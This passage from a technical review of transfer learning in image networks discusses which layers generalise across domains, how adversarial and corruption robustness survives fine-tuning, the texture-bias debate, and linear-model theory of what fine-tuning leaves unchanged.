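Chen and colleagues also compared whole networks across datasets. The average transferability was 106.30 for a set of flower photographs and 7.79 for CIFAR-10. They concluded that transferability falls as the amount of target data grows, and that the amount of data matters more than the distance between the target images and ImageNet.

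But they trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on every dataset, with 128 images per update. The CIFAR-10 network, with 50,000 training images, therefore received about 39,000 updates, while the flower network, with 1,088, received about 900. With over forty times as many updates, the CIFAR-10 network's weights had more opportunity to move, whether or not fitting the images required it. Transferability rose when the researchers took smaller samples from the same dataset, but with a fixed number of epochs, a smaller sample also means fewer updates. Training all networks for the same number of updates would separate the two explanations.

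Their finding about variety is more reliable, because they kept the number of images fixed while drawing them from more classes. Transferability fell as the colours and textures became more varied. The comparison between layers is also more reliable, since all layers of a network receive the same number of updates. Long training does not explain why some curves failed to fall with depth. The curve for the largest dataset, with about 121,000 photographs, fell normally above the second block, while the curve for the ultrasound set, with only about 1,700 images, did not.

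### Early filters that respond to the domain

Comparing early layers' outputs on old and new images is a more direct test of whether those layers are sensitive to a change in appearance. *Lightweight Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Convolutional Filter Reconstruction* (Aljundi and Tuytelaars, 2016) applies this test to an ImageNet-trained AlexNet fine-tuned on product pictures from Amazon. The two target domains are webcam pictures of similar objects and the same Amazon pictures in greyscale.

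For each filter, they trained a linear classifier $h$ to tell source images from target images using only that filter's output. The H-divergence is

$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h} \left| \Pr_{x \sim S}(h(x)=1) - \Pr_{x \sim T}(h(x)=1) \right|.$$

If the best classifier labels 90% of source images and 20% of target images as source, the divergence is 1.4. The divergence is 0 if the classifier can't distinguish source from target images and 2 if it separates them perfectly.

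The first layers had higher divergences than the later ones, but some first-layer filters gave almost the same distribution of outputs for both domains, while others gave very different ones. No later-layer filter matched so closely, presumably because each combines the outputs of several earlier filters, including some affected by the shift. Aljundi and Tuytelaars conclude that a filter can be generic, meaning it extracts useful information from any dataset, and still pass on the dataset's peculiarities. An edge detector works on both product pictures and webcam pictures, but its output also reflects the white backgrounds of the product pictures.

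This is better evidence than weight movement that early layers respond to a change in appearance, but the comparison across depth isn't quite fair. A first-layer filter in AlexNet gives the classifier a 55 by 55 map, or 3,025 values, while a filter in the top three convolutional layers gives it a 13 by 13 map, or 169 values. The extra values make separation easier in the first layer. A difference that a classifier can detect may also be harmless if it doesn't affect the output of the layers above.

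Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, also found that early layers were considerably more sensitive to shifts than deeper ones. Their measure, designed to be comparable between layers of different sizes, used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Their networks outlined cells, tumours and heart chambers in medical images. The shifts included artificial changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, as well as real changes of scanner.

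Their networks were U-nets, in which long skip connections copy early features directly to layers near the output. Removing the uppermost connection improved segmentation by up to 13% on images from other scanners, which suggests that the early features were hurting performance there. But it also improved segmentation by up to 10% on images from the original scanner, so sensitivity to the scanner can't be the only reason for the improvement.

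### Probing a vision transformer at every depth

Linear probes test whether a linear classifier can extract the information needed for a task from a layer's output. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (March 2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues trained probes after each of the 12 blocks of a vision transformer with 86 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The eleven datasets they used consisted of ordinary photographs, clip art, sketches, and five corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.

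On flower photographs, probes were most accurate on the last blocks. On corrupted images, accuracy peaked at an intermediate block and then fell towards the output. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on each dataset and probed it again, accuracy rose all the way to the last block, even on corrupted images. So the last blocks do well on the kind of data they were last trained on, and aren't inherently fragile. Fine-tuning trains them to make the same distinctions that the probe then tests.

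Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of how much each dataset differed from the pre-training data, so they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning. That order also reflects how hard each task is. Comparing CIFAR-10 with its corrupted versions reduces this problem because the classes stay the same and only the images' appearance changes, though noise makes any picture harder to classify.

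They also probed inside the blocks. In each block, after attention has mixed information between tokens, a normalisation step rescales each token. A feedforward network then expands the token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies an activation function that suppresses most negative values, and compresses the result back to 768. The block adds this result to the token's earlier value to give the block's output, which researchers normally probe. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best probe of each kind at any depth.

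| Dataset | After normalisation | After activation | After compression | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.62 | 91.64 | 95.23 | 96.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.20 | 85.30 | 89.98 | 92.07 |
| Pets | 89.51 | 83.46 | 85.80 | 89.18 |
| CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 79.05 | 80.20 | 70.85 | 77.95 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.75 | 71.15 | 60.90 | 67.75 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.95 | 63.35 | 58.00 | 59.80 |
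| Sketches | 33.07 | 34.90 | 28.45 | 32.99 |

Probes on the activations were the worst of the four on ordinary photographs and the best on corrupted images and sketches. Width alone can't explain their advantage there, although the activations have four times as many numbers for the probe to use. The expanded token has just as many numbers before the activation function, and a probe there reached only 59.90% on speckle noise. All of these figures come from one network with one kind of pre-training.

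### Fifteen models and eighteen datasets

In a much larger follow-up in November 2026, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues tested 15 vision models with between 22 million and 7 billion weights. The models came from four families: ViTs trained with labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3, both trained without labels, and AIMv2, trained to generate image patches and text. They tested each model on 18 datasets, giving 270 combinations of model and dataset.

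The activations gave the best probe in 64.8% of combinations, and the usual block output in only 5.9%. The activation in the final block was best more often than any other single layer. In the March study, though, activations in the final blocks did badly under strong shift. This may be partly because the first study used the extra summary token to summarise a block, while the second averaged over the image patches. Whether intermediate layers are best therefore depends on where inside the block one probes and how one pools the tokens.

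Choosing the best depth still helped. Moving the probe from its usual place on the final block's output to the final activation captured 41.9% of the largest possible gain on average, and choosing the best block for the activation probe raised this to 78.1%. The researchers used test accuracy to identify the best places, so the second figure is an upper limit on what a user could expect.

The gains were larger on datasets where the usual probe did badly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a probe with 99% accuracy has almost no room to improve. A controlled test avoids part of this problem. When probes trained on clean CIFAR-10 images were tested on increasingly corrupted ones, the best block moved towards the input, which room for improvement can't explain.

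Choosing the best place to probe helped less in model families that were pre-trained on more data. It removed 15.7% of the errors for the ViTs, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 and 7.6% for DINOv3. Odonnat and colleagues warn that the families also differ in other ways, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

### Probes on networks trained for the source domain

The studies by Odonnat and colleagues mostly trained and tested probes on the same target dataset. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, set a harder test by asking whether a probe trained only on source data works on the target. They froze published networks already trained on the source task and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They counted eight layers below the head in a ResNet.

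Three of their datasets contain spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and a network can rely on the background instead of the bird. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination the network handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. Probes trained on source data gave these results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Last layer below the head | Best earlier layer |
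|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA (faces, several correlations) | 20.8 | 46.0 |

The best layers were in the upper half of the network. Layer 7 did well on Waterbirds and layer 5 on CelebA. Uselis and Oh's "zero-shot" setting still needs a few labelled target images to choose the layer.

When the probe was trained on many target images, the gap between layers 7 and 8 on Waterbirds almost vanished (94.0% and 93.9%). The last layer evidently still contained the information about the bird. A probe trained on source data was more likely to use the background there, because in the source data the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does.

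The advantage was much smaller for other kinds of shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best earlier layer improved average accuracy by two to five points. The gain was only 0.34 points on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, and 0.91 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The large gains on faces and birds are therefore a poor guide to what an ImageNet classifier would gain on drawings.

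To explain the results, Uselis and Oh measured how far test images lie from training images of the same group, relative to the distance among the training images. If the mean squared distance is 10 among training images and 14 between training and test images, the sensitivity score is $|1 - 14/10| = 0.4$. For rare groups in the face datasets, the score was highest at the last layer. This may reflect memorisation more than a change in appearance, because both sets show the same group. A network that has memorised a few blond men from its training set may place them close together and new blond men elsewhere.

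They report similar results for corrupted images, which seems to conflict with Aljundi and Tuytelaars's finding that early filters diverge most. But a classifier can separate two sets of images using a small, consistent difference in brightness that may hardly affect the average distance between them. A first layer could therefore have high divergence and a low sensitivity score on the same images.

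### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues offer an explanation for why probes can do worse on later layers. They trained networks from random weights on small images and found that each network split into two parts. The lower part, the extractor, builds features that already let a linear classifier separate the classes. The upper part, the tunnel, compresses these features and adds little accuracy. They placed the start of the tunnel where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the tunnel started at layer 7 of 19.

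In the tunnel, images of the same class move closer together and the classes move apart. The number of independent directions in the features falls to roughly the number of classes, or ten for CIFAR-10. Ten directions are enough to separate those classes but leave little room for details that might distinguish others. The accuracy of probes trained on ten classes from CIFAR-100 usually peaked just before the tunnel and then fell. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels.

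If this happened in all networks, the common practice of using the last layer's features from an ImageNet model would be a mistake. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether it does, using 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. They measured the strength of a tunnel by dividing the last layer's probe accuracy on a new dataset by that of the best layer. If the best layer reaches 80% and the last layer 60%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. They called a tunnel strong if the network retained less than 80% and negligible if it retained 95% or more.

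Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels and four had negligible ones. Most of these networks had trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at various resolutions, and the rest on CIFAR. Randomly cropping and mirroring the training images raised the average accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. More classes also helped a great deal, even when the total number of images stayed at 10,000. More images per class had much less effect. Higher resolution also weakened the tunnel, while greater depth strengthened it.

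ImageNet-1k has a thousand classes, and networks usually train on it at high resolution with augmented images, so one would expect weak tunnels. Harun and colleagues tested eight widely used models pre-trained on it and found no tunnel in most, but a weak one in ResNet-50. Their revised hypothesis is that the tunnel starts later when the training images are more diverse, and that there is no tunnel when they are diverse enough.

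This seems to conflict with the March study, in which the last blocks of an ImageNet-21k transformer did worse than intermediate ones. The test images may explain the difference. Harun and colleagues used mostly clean pictures of other subjects, such as aircraft, birds and pets, while the clearest declines in the March study were on heavily corrupted images. Diverse pre-training may keep the last layers useful for new classes without making them robust to noise and blur.

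Architecture also affects which layer is best. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six ImageNet-1k models on 15 classes and measured how well each layer separated five classes left out of fine-tuning. Each model's best layer was usually the same for photographs and Chinese calligraphy, but it differed between models. It was fairly early in a ViT and at the final stage in Swin, another transformer. The ViT was 97% accurate on the 15 photograph classes and Swin was 95% accurate, but on the left-out classes their best probes reached 90% and 67% respectively. Fine-tuning can therefore make the last layer best for the classes it trains on but not for others.

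### Why the two methods point to different layers

A weight-change score measures a single layer, whereas a probe at block 8 tests the combined work of blocks 1 to 8. If blur weakens the first layer's output, probes at all depths may lose accuracy, but the peak of the accuracy curve need not move towards the first layer. A peak in the middle therefore doesn't show that the first layer works well under the shift.

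Linear probes also disadvantage early layers for a reason unrelated to distribution shift. A first-layer filter responds to an edge or a patch of colour, and no weighted sum of such responses will reliably distinguish a cat from a dog. Later layers have to combine them first. The first layer can therefore score poorly on a probe and still be good to keep, just as copied first layers worked for new ImageNet classes.

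Both methods can produce a curve that peaks in the middle layers, but the curves are low at the input end for different reasons. The weight-change curve is low there because the first layer's weights change a lot relative to their size, while the probe curve is low because the network has not yet built features that a linear classifier can use. The methods agree better at the output end, where large weight changes and poor probe results are both consistent with features that are too specific to the original task.

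In these probe studies, the layers that generalise best are usually in the middle or upper half of the network. The results are sometimes summarised as showing that "earlier layers" generalise better, where "earlier" means earlier than the last layer. They are useful for choosing which layer of a frozen network to build a classifier on. Choosing which block to retrain is a different problem, and selective fine-tuning on corrupted images shows that the best choice can be the first block.

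## Adversarial attacks and image corruptions after transfer

A feature is robust if small changes to an image barely affect it. Generic features need not be robust, because ImageNet training optimizes only for accuracy on ImageNet photographs. A pre-trained network's features could work well for new classes but fail when someone alters the pixels slightly.

### Adversarial perturbations and non-robust features

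An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible, that an attacker computes to make a network misclassify it. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a network with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta).$$

The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$, so a few pixels may change more if the others change less.

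The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each one, brings the total change to the image back within the allowed limit. AutoAttack runs several attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all of them fail.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial attacks exploit non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary images but can be flipped by a tiny change. As an invented example, suppose that colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values between 0 and 255, contain a faint fixed pattern. In pictures of cats it shifts each value up or down by 0.3 on average, and in pictures of dogs the shifts are reversed. If each value also varies at random with a standard deviation of about 20, nobody could see the pattern. But a filter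 that adds up all the values, using the signs of the cat pattern, averages out the random variation, so cats score almost six standard deviations above zero and dogs as far below. This feature is nearly perfect on ordinary images, yet shifting every value by 0.5 against the pattern makes almost every cat score as a dog.

Networks that resist attacks are usually less accurate on ordinary images. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, note that the hypothesis would explain this, because such networks must give up features that are useful within one dataset.

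### Attacks on fine-tuned networks

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ones that started from ImageNet weights, on seven target datasets. One of these, Alphabet, is an artificial set of noisy images of the 26 letters. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary images and under two attacks with $\epsilon = 0.5$, apparently half a level on the 0–255 pixel scale. "Tuned" means full fine-tuning.

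| Dataset | Ordinary, scratch | Ordinary, tuned | PGD, scratch | PGD, tuned | AutoAttack, scratch | AutoAttack, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 89.8 | 40.2 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| NICO | 81.3 | 94.3 | 53.5 | 28.3 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 92.0 | 56.0 | 27.9 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 81.3 | 53.6 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Food | 74.5 | 78.9 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
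| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 1.3 | 18.6 | 0.4 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 2.9 | 99.7 | 0.0 |

The comparison is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the network trained from scratch and the fine-tuned one are equally accurate on ordinary images. Under a PGD attack, the network trained from scratch classifies 57.3% of images correctly and the fine-tuned one 1.3%. Linear probing does even worse than full fine-tuning, with 0% on CIFAR-10 and 3.4% on Pets, so freezing the pre-trained layers gives no protection if their features are fragile.

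The gap between the fine-tuned and from-scratch networks is much smaller on most of the photograph datasets under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, the from-scratch networks have between 2.5% and 13.1% accuracy on the first five datasets, and the fine-tuned network does better on Flowers. The fine-tuned network also does better on Food under FGSM with $\epsilon = 2$, with 5.0% accuracy compared with 4.3% for the from-scratch network. These two results contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that the fine-tuned networks were worse under every additional attack.

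PGD also seems to have overstated the robustness of some networks trained from scratch. The Flowers network kept 39.3% accuracy under PGD with $\epsilon = 2$, but AutoAttack had reduced it to 3.5% with $\epsilon = 0.5$. Every change allowed at 0.5 is also allowed at 2, so its true accuracy under attack at 2 can't be above 3.5%, and PGD must have missed perturbations that fool the network. One known cause is that the loss becomes almost flat when a network is very confident, which leaves the attack without a useful gradient. The evidence that ImageNet weights make a network more fragile is therefore strong for CIFAR-10 and Alphabet and weaker for the larger photographs.

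### Evidence that the weakness is inherited

Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations to find out where the fragility comes from. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most images, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new change for each image. The team computed these patterns on the ImageNet-trained network before fine-tuning and added them to images from the target datasets. Accuracy fell clearly in the fine-tuned networks but hardly at all in those trained from scratch.

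Adversarial patterns computed on the finished Alphabet networks were also applied to the same networks at earlier stages of training. The pattern for the fine-tuned network already worked at the very start of fine-tuning, which suggests that the network did not learn this weakness from the letters. The pattern looked like noise, but when it was shown alone, the network classified it as the letter "A" with 100% confidence. The pattern for the network trained from scratch contained visible edges of an "A".

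These tests show that fine-tuning leaves many of the pre-trained network's weaknesses in place, as expected if fine-tuned networks stay in the same loss basin as their starting weights. They don't show whether a network trained from scratch has fewer weaknesses or just different ones. The evidence for that comparison comes from the direct attacks in the table.

Accuracy fell more under PGD on datasets whose features were further from ImageNet's, and models lost nearly all their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. CIFAR-10 has similar subjects to ImageNet, such as cats and trucks, but its images are only 32 pixels wide, so its distance from ImageNet probably reflects the images' appearance more than their content.

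Larger networks were more accurate under attack, with the average over the seven datasets rising from 16.7% for ResNet-18 to 29.6% for a much larger residual network. The pre-training images also affected robustness. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained one network on ten animal classes from ImageNet and another on CIFAR-10, using 50,000 images for each, and fine-tuned both on Pets. The ImageNet network was more accurate on ordinary images (75.9% against 62.9%) but less accurate under attack (17.0% against 26.5%). They attribute this to the richer content of ImageNet photographs, though the two sources also differ in resolution.

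### Adversarially robust pre-training

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by computing an attack on each training image and adjusting the weights to classify the altered image correctly. This minimises the maximum loss in the formula above. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks this way and tested them on ordinary images from 12 other datasets. The robust networks were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet but matched or beat them after transfer.

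Robust pre-training helped most when the features were frozen. Linear probing on CIFAR-10 reached 95.5% with a robust network and 81.3% with a standard one. On CIFAR-100, it reached 81.2% and 60.1%, respectively. Full fine-tuning reduced the CIFAR-10 gap to one percentage point (98.7% against 97.7%). On the flower and pet datasets, the two networks performed almost equally with either method.

The best level of robustness also varied by dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best networks were trained against fairly large perturbations ($\epsilon$ of 3 and 1), while for most other datasets the best values were about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspected that a network trained to ignore large perturbations also ignores fine detail, which matters less in small images. To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The effect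 of $\epsilon$ on the other datasets then resembled its effect on the CIFAR ones. So robust features transfer better partly because they suit images without fine detail.

Utrera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 14,400 fine-tuned networks. Robust pre-training helped most when there were few target images, and on the two datasets least like ImageNet, street numbers and handwritten Japanese characters. Training the head along with the top one or three convolutional blocks worked better than training the head alone or with nine blocks.

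Unlike those two studies, Zhang and colleagues attacked the networks after transfer. They applied ordinary full fine-tuning to robust ImageNet weights and repeated the PGD attack. Accuracy under attack was 66.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.3% for training from scratch, and 75.4% on Pets, compared with 40.2%. Training from scratch was better only on Cars and, by a negligible margin, Alphabet. The fragility therefore depends on the features that pre-training produces and is not a necessary result of pre-training on ImageNet. However, these accuracies come from PGD alone and could be too high.

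### How much robustness survives fine-tuning

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested how many layers of a robust network they could retrain before it lost its robustness. They started with robust networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without ImageNet pre-training, and divided each into 17 blocks. They gave the block nearest the output new random weights and trained it on ordinary images from the same dataset, then did the same with the last two blocks, and so on. Robustness stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the last blocks, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more. The lower layers evidently supply features that stay stable under attack, and a new classifier can use them without adversarial training.

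The same approach worked at least partly with ImageNet weights. A robust ResNet-50 with only its last layer retrained reached 88.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 22.7% under PGD with $\epsilon = 5$, while a standard ResNet-50 scored 90.5% and 0.01%. The robust network's lower accuracy on ordinary images contradicts the results of Salman and colleagues. Utrera and colleagues attribute this to the kind of adversarial training, since their own networks transferred best when training limited the Euclidean length of the change to the image rather than the change to each pixel.

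To train all layers without losing robustness, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust network:

$$\min_{w,\theta} \; L\big(z(x,\theta), y, w\big) + \lambda \,\lVert z(x,\theta) - z_0(x,\theta^*) \rVert_2,$$

where $z$ is the output of the layer below the head, $z_0$ is the same output in the original robust network, $w$ is the head's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 and attacked it with $\epsilon = 8$:

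| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all layers, $\lambda = 0.0000001$ | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| all layers, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| all layers, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| head only | 72.05 | 17.70 |

With a moderate penalty, the network kept as much robustness as with frozen layers and was seven points more accurate on ordinary images. With almost no penalty, full fine-tuning destroyed nearly all the robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured a much higher 66.1% on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning, but their perturbations were about a sixteenth of the size. Fine-tuned networks may withstand very small perturbations but not larger ones.

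### Noise, blur and weather

Users are more likely to encounter noise, blur or snow than a deliberate attack. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether resistance to such corruptions carries over from ImageNet to finding objects, labelling every pixel of a scene, and classifying CIFAR-10 images. They used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with artificially altered images, using either ANT or DeepAug+. They compared these with an ordinary ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, neither of which had this special training. They applied 15 kinds of corruption and measured the share of its normal score that each network lost.

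With the pre-trained layers frozen, much of the robustness carried over. On noisy scenes, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 49.0% of its pixel-labelling score, while the ANT version lost 17.8% and Swin-T lost 13.6%. Blur was harder to resist. It reduced the ordinary network's object-detection score by 44.0% and that of DeepAug+, the best of the four, by 29.3%.

After full fine-tuning, the specially trained ResNets still did better than the ordinary one at object detection and pixel labelling, but Swin-T did best on both. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. This is plausible, but they compared only two architectures, and standard Swin training uses heavier image augmentation than older ResNet training, which may explain part of Swin-T's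 advantage.

They also fine-tuned the adversarially trained ResNet-50s from Salman and colleagues. The network trained against the smallest perturbations resisted corruption best on ImageNet but worst on the new tasks, which they took as evidence that adversarial training doesn't help corruption robustness transfer. Networks trained against larger perturbations lost a smaller share of their score on the new tasks, but they also started from lower scores on clean images, so they aren't necessarily more useful. Robustness to one kind of change on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to robustness after fine-tuning. Engineers can also include corrupted images in fine-tuning.

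### Replacing the first layers of CLIP

The most direct evidence about which layers provide adversarial robustness comes from a vision-language model rather than an ImageNet classifier. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the standard CLIP image encoder with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial ImageNet images. They replaced the standard layers with robust ones, one module at a time from the input end, and tested each hybrid with AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 4/255$, or four levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

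On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, standard CLIP scored 0% under attack. Replacing only the embedding layer raised accuracy to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. Further replacements added little. On Flowers, which was not part of the adversarial fine-tuning, replacing the deeper layers lowered accuracy both with and without an attack. Nie and colleagues conclude that the deep layers had overfitted to ImageNet and that it is better to change only the shallow ones.

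The experiments always replaced layers from the input end upwards, which left little for the deeper layers to improve. Replacing layers from the output end downwards would show whether robust deep layers help on their own. The result does show that the upper layers of standard CLIP work well under attack if the layers below give them stable input.

The robust embedding layer had become a low-pass filter, responding more to broad structure and less to fine detail, where much of the adversarial change lies. The first attention module's output had come to depend very little on the image. Its outputs for a blank white image and for random photographs had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

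Nie and colleagues imitated both effects in an otherwise unchanged CLIP by blurring the input slightly and mixing a fixed pattern into the output of the first attention module. They needed only 2,000 training images to find the pattern. Over 16 datasets, the modified model averaged 67.0% accuracy on ordinary images and 57.2% under AutoAttack. FARE, a version of CLIP with all its image layers adversarially fine-tuned, averaged 56.2% and 52.8%.

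The scores under attack are surprisingly high. FARE lost only 3.4 points, whereas the robust ImageNet network of Shafahi and colleagues fell from 59% to about 27% under perturbations of similar size. Stronger attacks have defeated many earlier defences, so a test with an attack designed for FARE would be valuable.

### Texture bias

The best-known claim about fragile features in ImageNet networks is that the networks recognise texture rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. The standard score for shape preference is $n_s/(n_s + n_t)$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture.

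Texture bias depends partly on training. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined the effects of augmentation, training objective and architecture, and found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally less biased toward texture. It also distinguished the shape information a network contains from the information it uses to classify images.

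Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original interpretation. In the mixed images, the texture also filled the background, so it covered more area than the shape, and it often brought colours and bits of outline with it. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, and 83% when the image was cut into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts of objects, it kept only 28%, compared with 62% for the same architecture with a modern training recipe and 76% for people. The network with basic training seemed to depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

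Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and smoothing leaves some texture behind, so these figures don't measure either cue in isolation. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both approaches, noting that a network with 8% accuracy on shapes and 2% on textures gets the same bias score as one with 80% and 20%. When ImageNet networks could choose from all classes, their average accuracy on the original mixed images was only 4% for shape and 21% for texture, so the standard score ignores most of their answers. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still describes traditional convolutional networks as biased towards texture. Their preference for texture on mixed images is well established, but it no longer supports the general claim that they ignore shape.

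Relying more on shape doesn't necessarily make a network robust to attacks or better at transfer. Utrera and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were more accurate than a standard network on images whose textures had been replaced (20.1% against 11.4%). But an ImageNet network trained only on such images was more vulnerable to attack than a standard one, with 39.6% accuracy against 52.1% at the smaller of two perturbation sizes. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained only on texture-replaced images also transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset they compared.

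The most useful cue also depends on the target images. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks from scratch on aerial and satellite images, smoothing away texture reduced accuracy much more than it did for ordinary photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of their colour medical datasets. Suppressing texture or colour to make a pre-trained network more robust may therefore remove information that the new task needs.

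## What theory says fine-tuning changes and leaves alone

Perturbations that fool an ImageNet network often still fool it after fine-tuning on other images, so fine-tuning must leave part of the network unchanged. Proofs about small models show which part, using the fact that gradient descent changes the weights that multiply the input only along directions present in the fine-tuning data.

Write each image as a list $x$ of $d$ pixel values, and suppose that a model uses the image only through a weighted sum $w^\top x$. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on training image $x_i$, the gradient is

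$$\nabla_w \sum_i \ell_i(w^\top x_i) = \sum_i \ell_i'(w^\top x_i)\, x_i .$$

Each update therefore adds multiples of the training images to $w$. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to all the training images, so that $u^\top x_i = 0$ for every $i$, then no update changes $w^\top u$, however long training lasts. The simplest example is a pixel that is black in every training image, because its weight is always multiplied by zero and so never receives a gradient. A thousand colour images of 32 by 32 pixels span at most 1,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,072 in which the weights keep their starting values.

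### Logistic regression

Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out the consequences for logistic regression, which classifies an input by the sign of $w^\top x$. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the loss is $\sum \log(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x})$. They proved that gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\mathrm{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\mathrm{init}},$$

where $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. The term $w^*_{\mathrm{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to the data. Within the span, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it from any start. Outside the span, the updates change nothing.

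For example, let $x_1$ be 1 for an animal with a cat-like shape and $-1$ for one with a dog-like shape, and let $x_2$ be 1 at night and 0 by day. A positive score means "cat". The training set has eight daytime photographs, four of each shape, and the label matches the shape in three out of four. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 3/4 to the label that matches the shape. Training therefore brings $w_1$ to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ from any starting value and leaves $w_2$ unchanged.

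A cat at night has $x = (1, 1)$ and scores $1.10 + w_2$. If pre-training included night photographs and brought $w_2$ to 0, the score is 1.10 and the model correctly predicts "cat". If $w_2$ started at a random value of $-2$, the score is $-0.90$ and the model predicts "dog". Pre-training on night photographs that mostly showed dogs could also leave $w_2$ at $-2$ and cause the same error. All these models make identical predictions on daytime photographs, so testing on those photographs would not distinguish them.

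Now suppose the fine-tuning set includes night photographs, mostly of dogs. The fine-tuning data alone then determines both weights, so the model treats darkness as evidence for a dog however it was pre-trained. Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that pre-training can help with out-of-support shifts but not in-support ones, and then tested this rule on image networks.

The rule is broader than the theorem, because an unfamiliar input can still lie in the span of the training data. For example, doubling every pixel value in a training image produces a brighter image that is a multiple of the original, so in the linear model the starting weights have no effect on the brighter image's score. This holds even if no training image was nearly as bright.

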